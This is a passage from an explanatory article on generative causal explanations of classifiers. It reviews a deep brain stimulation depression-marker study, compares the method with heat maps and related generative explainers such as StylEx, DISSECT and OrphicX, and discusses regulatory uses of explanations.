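The researchers also used videos of the weekly interviews to train a separate classifier of facial expressions for each patient, without using the brain recordings. Patients whose SDC improved early also tended to show an early change in expression (Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, was 0.89). This makes a fault in the recording device a less likely explanation for the change in SDC. However, the facial classifiers also learned from the first and last months, so they could have picked up other changes over time.

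The SDC also responded to changes in treatment. In the week after each of eight voltage increases, it fell by an average of 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, while symptom scores showed no consistent change. The SDC may detect improvement before the symptom scale does, but the higher voltage may also have altered the recorded signal without yet affecting the illness.

In one patient, P003, the SDC reached "stable response" well before the symptom score did. The researchers found that rising anxiety had kept the score high while core depressive symptoms stayed the same, and the psychiatrist's notes were consistent with this. This explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after seeing the disagreement. The test would be stronger if they specified in advance which symptoms the SDC should follow.

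Even an SDC that tracked recovery perfectly would not show what causes depression, because the method makes the SDC a cause of only the classifier's output. The increase in beta activity could contribute to recovery, result from it, or be another effect of the stimulation. Raising the voltage cannot show which of these is true, because it may affect mood in ways that do not involve beta activity.

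### The patient who relapsed

P001 was the only patient tested whose data had not been used to train the final classifier or GCE. This patient started the 24 weeks with few symptoms and relapsed after about four months. The SDC rose above its threshold of 0.5 in week 12, and the symptom score showed the relapse in week 17. Over the whole period, the two measures indicated the same state 75 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated the probability of such a match by chance at 0.029.

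This case is valuable because P001 got worse over time while the other five got better. If the SDC had only measured time since surgery, it should have fallen in P001 too.

The five-week lead is harder to interpret. The 75 per cent figure treats a week as an error if the SDC indicated illness but the symptom score did not, yet the researchers interpret these same weeks as an early warning. Data from a single relapse cannot show how often the SDC would rise without a relapse following. The analysis was also retrospective, so no doctor had to act on the warning. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know which SDC value corresponds to clinical response. They used a threshold of 0.5 here and 0.35 for the comparison with facial expressions, but a doctor would need a fixed value before treatment began.

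### Follow-up in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, no group appeared to have published a replication of the SDC or a trial in which doctors used it to guide treatment. The team had begun to check its findings in a second group of patients at Mount Sinai in New York, according to the US National Institutes of Health news release *Researchers discover biomarker for tracking depression recovery*.

The clearest later report is *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Martinez-Nunez, Rozell and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a meeting held in August 2024. The summary of Rozell's keynote describes the marker as generalising to new patient populations and showing promise in case studies of clinical decisions, but gives no patient numbers or accuracy figures. Another section, on the work of Rozell's collaborator Helen Mayberg, calls the marker validated but adds "replication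 unpublished". Some supporting data may therefore exist, but other researchers cannot yet assess them.

Publications from 2026 remain cautious. The handbook chapter *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* says research with these devices has "begun to uncover" objective markers of recovery, and cites the original 24-week study. The editorial *Bridging electrophysiological markers from preclinical to clinical neuropsychiatric research* argues that markers in general need replication and independent validation before they guide decisions about individual patients.

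Related studies address other questions. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (2025) reports on 26 patients in Shanghai, but concerns a different brain target and looks for signals that predict who will benefit. Mount Sinai's *Study Identifies Brain Pathways Linked to Sustained Improvement* (2026) concerns the same target as the SDC study, but examines which nerve pathways the stimulation should reach. Martinez-Nunez and colleagues also describe a randomised trial that the device maker Abbott is planning, with 100 patients at up to 25 US sites. Its main outcome is the reduction in depressive symptoms after 12 months. The trial would provide the comparison group that the 2023 study lacked, but it would test the treatment rather than the SDC.

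## Comparison with other ways of explaining a model

Researchers usually explain a prediction either by scoring parts of the input or by showing an altered input that gets a different prediction. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) lists generative causal explanations as a separate line of research. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared the GCE only with scoring methods, but later experiments with methods more like it also help evaluate its design.

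### Heat maps

The most widespread explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, which colour each part of an image according to its importance for the prediction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues took the first 3 and the first 8 in their validation set and explained the classifier's predictions with the GCE and four heat-map methods:

- LIME hides random patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.
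- DeepSHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to the difference between this prediction and the average one. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players.
- Integrated Gradients gradually turns a black image into the digit and adds up each pixel's effect on the prediction along the way.
- L2X trains a second network to select the few patches that provide the most information about the prediction.

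All four methods give each pixel or patch a single score, which cannot separate a digit's loop from its slant. For example, the blank pixels to the left of a 3's upper curve fill with ink when the loop closes to make an 8, but some of them also fill when the 3 slants or thickens. A heat map can mark these pixels as important without showing which change matters. The GCE shows the changes in separate rows. Varying α closes the loops and changes the class, while varying one of the β factors rotates the digit without changing the class.

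Two NeurIPS reviewers of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper doubted that heat maps could be compared with generated samples. One called the exercise "not really a comparison" and maintained this objection after reading the authors' reply. The other found it strange to set the two side by side. Their doubts are reasonable because judging two digits by eye demonstrates that a sweep can show something a heat map cannot, but not that it helps people more. A better test would give people one kind of explanation or the other and ask them to predict the classifier's output for new images.

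Heat maps also have practical advantages. LIME, for example, needs neither a generative model nor gradients, so it works with a commercial service that returns only probabilities. If a classifier relies on a mark in the corner of a scan, a heat map can highlight that mark. But *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a generative explainer called StylEx, argues that heat maps are poor at showing properties without a location, such as size or colour. They also show which part of an image to change, but not how to change it.

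### Named concepts and unnamed factors

A sweep does show how the image changes, but a person still has to say what the change is. Some methods avoid this problem by starting with a named concept. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The two terms are the classifier's average output for images I with and without the concept. If adding glasses to otherwise unchanged faces raised the average probability of "old" from 0.5 to 0.7, the effect would be 0.2. Because this is an average causal effect, it can miss individual effects that cancel out. Measuring it also requires labelled examples, so someone must first suspect that glasses matter. The GCE can find a factor that nobody suspected, but the user has to name it.

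Naming a factor is difficult because sweeping it changes everything the decoder associates with it. If a sweep makes a face look older, the skin, hair and glasses may all change together, and two users may choose different names. A user can check a name by changing only the named feature in a real image, for example by drawing the strokes that close a 3's loops. If the prediction stays the same, the name is probably wrong or incomplete.

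*Explaining in Style* tested whether people agree on what to call an attribute. Participants watched animations of one attribute changing and described the change in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the leading attribute of a perceived-age classifier. The descriptions had a word in common for all but one StylEx attribute, but less than half the time for attributes from an ordinary image generator.

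The researchers used only images of faces, cats and dogs for this test because laypeople know them well, so participants might agree less about medical scans. Even when participants agree on "glasses", the classifier might instead rely on a subtler change that accompanies glasses.

### Training with and without the classifier

Disentanglement methods also learn unnamed factors, but they do not need a classifier. beta-VAE gives extra weight to the VAE penalty that encourages independent factors. InfoGAN trains some of its factors to be informative about the generated image, using a term similar to I(α; X), whereas the GCE uses I(α; Y). Slant affects many of a digit's pixels, so InfoGAN may well learn a factor for it, but knowing the slant barely helps predict whether the classifier will choose 3 or 8.

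One reviewer argued that a model with well-separated factors and good samples would do the same job as the GCE, and wanted it compared with such models rather than with heat maps. A user could, for example, train a beta-VAE, measure the information flow from each factor to the classifier's output, and select the influential ones. This would work if the beta-VAE happened to capture what matters to the classifier in a few factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test this alternative.

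The StylEx experiments suggest when a generator trained without the classifier would fail to explain it. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by many numbers called style coordinates. During training, the generator receives the classifier's output for each image, and a penalty discourages reconstructions that change this output. A search then finds the coordinates that most affect the classifier. The researchers measured how often changing up to ten of them reversed the classifier's decision, then repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

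| Classifier | Decisions reversed, generator trained without the classifier | Decisions reversed, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator had already learned the relevant features for faces, but for retinal scans it produced only images of the "healthy" class. This supports GCE's central idea of involving the classifier in training, especially when decisions depend on small details. The difference between a 3 and an 8 is easy to see, so an ordinary VAE might have done almost as well on those digits.

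The cat and dog result is relevant to another reviewer's question about classifiers that use many factors. Ten attributes reversed only a quarter of these decisions, and 40 were needed to reverse 94 per cent. A GCE with one or two causal factors would have to combine many attributes in each factor, which would make the factors harder to name.

*Explaining in Style* describes the GCE as the earlier method closest in spirit to its own, but criticises it for working only on small images and for not showing explanations that change more than one attribute. The second criticism is a little harsh, since the GCE for clothing had two causal factors, although its sweeps changed them one at a time.

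### Finding several distinct causes

The GCE scores its causal factors jointly, so nothing in the causal term makes each one represent a different feature. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a network to make the factors differ. The network compares an image before and after a change and predicts which factor caused it. Training rewards the generator when the prediction is right, so each factor has to make a recognisably different change.

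DISSECT was tested on classifiers with known faults, which the GCE's image experiments did not include. One was a smile classifier trained on photographs in which all the smiling people had blond hair or a fringe and all the others had dark hair and no fringe. One DISSECT factor made the hair blond and another added a fringe, so the method exposed both faults. An earlier method, adapted to learn two factors, found the same change twice. In artificial images of skin lesions, DISSECT also showed that a melanoma classifier was relying on surgical markings.

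The same study tested several VAEs trained with a reward for making the classifier's output sensitive to some of their factors. On images of simple 3D shapes, the classifier gave the images they altered the intended class only about half the time, which is no better than chance, compared with 98.7 per cent for DISSECT. These VAEs resemble the GCE, but their reward depends on the effect of tiny changes to individual images, while the GCE's causal term covers the whole range of α. Their failure shows that adding a classifier to a VAE's training is not enough to produce a useful explanation, though it does not show that a GCE would fail too.

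### An application to graphs

*OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) uses an objective like the GCE's to explain graph neural networks, which classify sets of connected items such as the atoms in a molecule. It maximises the information flow from its causal factors while keeping the generated graphs realistic. It also has terms that favour small explanations and preserve the classifier's prediction.

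Causal reasoning does more work here than in the GCE. In the causal model that Lin and colleagues assume, the attributes of the items, such as each atom's chemical element, influence both the factors and the prediction. Information flow therefore no longer equals mutual information, and the method has to calculate

P(y | do(Z_c)) = Σ_X P(y | Z_c, X) P(X)

Z_c stands for the causal factors and X for the attributes. The formula averages over the attributes in the whole dataset, not just those that tend to occur with a particular Z_c. This removes the part of the association that the attributes create. The GCE doesn't need this step because nothing in its causal graph influences α.

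An OrphicX explanation is a part of the graph, such as a carbon ring with an NO₂ group, that a chemist can recognise and name. Lin and colleagues checked whether the classifier gave this part the same label as the whole graph. On a standard set of artificial graphs, the labels matched for 82.4 per cent of explanations with five connections, compared with 67.6 per cent for the best competing method. With six connections, the figures were 97.1 and 94.1 per cent.

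They also added noise to the factors for a set of molecules, much as O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues randomised theirs. The strongest noise reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93.5 to 82.6 per cent when added to the causal factors, but only to 92.6 per cent when added to the others. When they trained without the causal term, influence on the prediction spread across all the factors, which again supports training with the classifier.

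Lin and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for an evaluation measure and for its use of causal language, but do not present OrphicX as an extension of the GCE. The StylEx, DISSECT and OrphicX studies did not use a GCE as a baseline, so their results cannot show how well one would do on the same tasks.

### Features inside a language model

The GCE learns factors that describe a classifier's inputs, while much research on language models looks for features inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these lists from a large collection of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the model's output changes. Some sparse autoencoders are also trained to keep the model's predictions the same when the rebuilt activations replace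 the originals.

Sparse autoencoders and generative causal explanations (GCEs) both learn factors without labels and test them by intervention, but neither names the factors. A sparse autoencoder can reveal steps in the model's computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the altered activations may be ones that no real text would produce. A GCE aims to keep its altered inputs realistic, but it cannot show how the classifier turns an input into a prediction. It also needs a decoder whose output can change smoothly, which suits images better than words. Sparse autoencoders grew out of older work on sparse coding, so the similarity is not evidence that the GCE influenced them.

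### What explanations are for

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that explanation methods can give people a deceptively incomplete understanding of a system, or false assurance that it is fair. They concede that this may be especially true of the GCE, because it consists of neural networks that are themselves hard to understand.

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* cites Cynthia Rudin's article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. For important decisions, she recommends models that people can follow from the start, such as short lists of rules, which she argues are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features.

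The argument about accuracy of explanations applies only partly to the GCE, because every prediction in a sweep comes from the real classifier, not a simpler substitute. The sweep can still omit details that the decoder loses, and users can misread it. The case for interpretable models is strongest for decisions such as loans, where the data are already named quantities like income. It is weaker for photographs, because a short list of rules about pixels is unlikely to classify them well.

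In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) used five case studies to examine what governments want from explanations. He argued that the explanation methods researchers develop are often too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for policymakers to use.

A GCE would be poorly suited to explaining loan rejections under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, and its rules say that these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In 2022 the regulator warned that explanations based on approximate models might not meet this standard. In the earlier loan example, changing α raised education along with income, although the classifier ignored education. A lender who gave both as reasons would mislead the applicant.

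The GCE is better suited to a company's internal checks. The US Federal Reserve's non-binding guidelines, SR 11-7, advise banks to have independent teams challenge a model's design and to test the model in various ways, because a single test is rarely enough. A GCE could be one of these tests. For example, if changing α altered features closely linked to race, the bank would know to investigate.

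Binding rules in a heavily regulated industry could create a similar role. A 2021 Colorado law targets unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside data and predictive models. O'Shaughnessy found that the state regulator was unlikely to have the resources to evaluate technical explanations, and that early discussions focused on testing outcomes, using names and addresses to estimate customers' race. An insurer that found a disparity could use a GCE internally to look for the cause.

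Explanations could also serve as evidence in court. The proposed EU AI Liability Directive would have let judges order companies to disclose information about AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. An expert witness could still present a GCE, but O'Shaughnessy thinks explanations are unlikely to prove that an algorithm caused a specific harm. A court would need to know why the model treated one person as it did, and the GCE's reconstruction of that person's data might omit the decisive detail.

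The remaining use is broad transparency, without any requirement to explain. A 2019 Idaho law opens to public inspection the data and records behind pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Outside researchers could use this material to train a GCE if they could also run the model. But the tool in one Idaho county was a questionnaire with eight equally weighted questions, so anyone who read it could already see how each answer affected the score.
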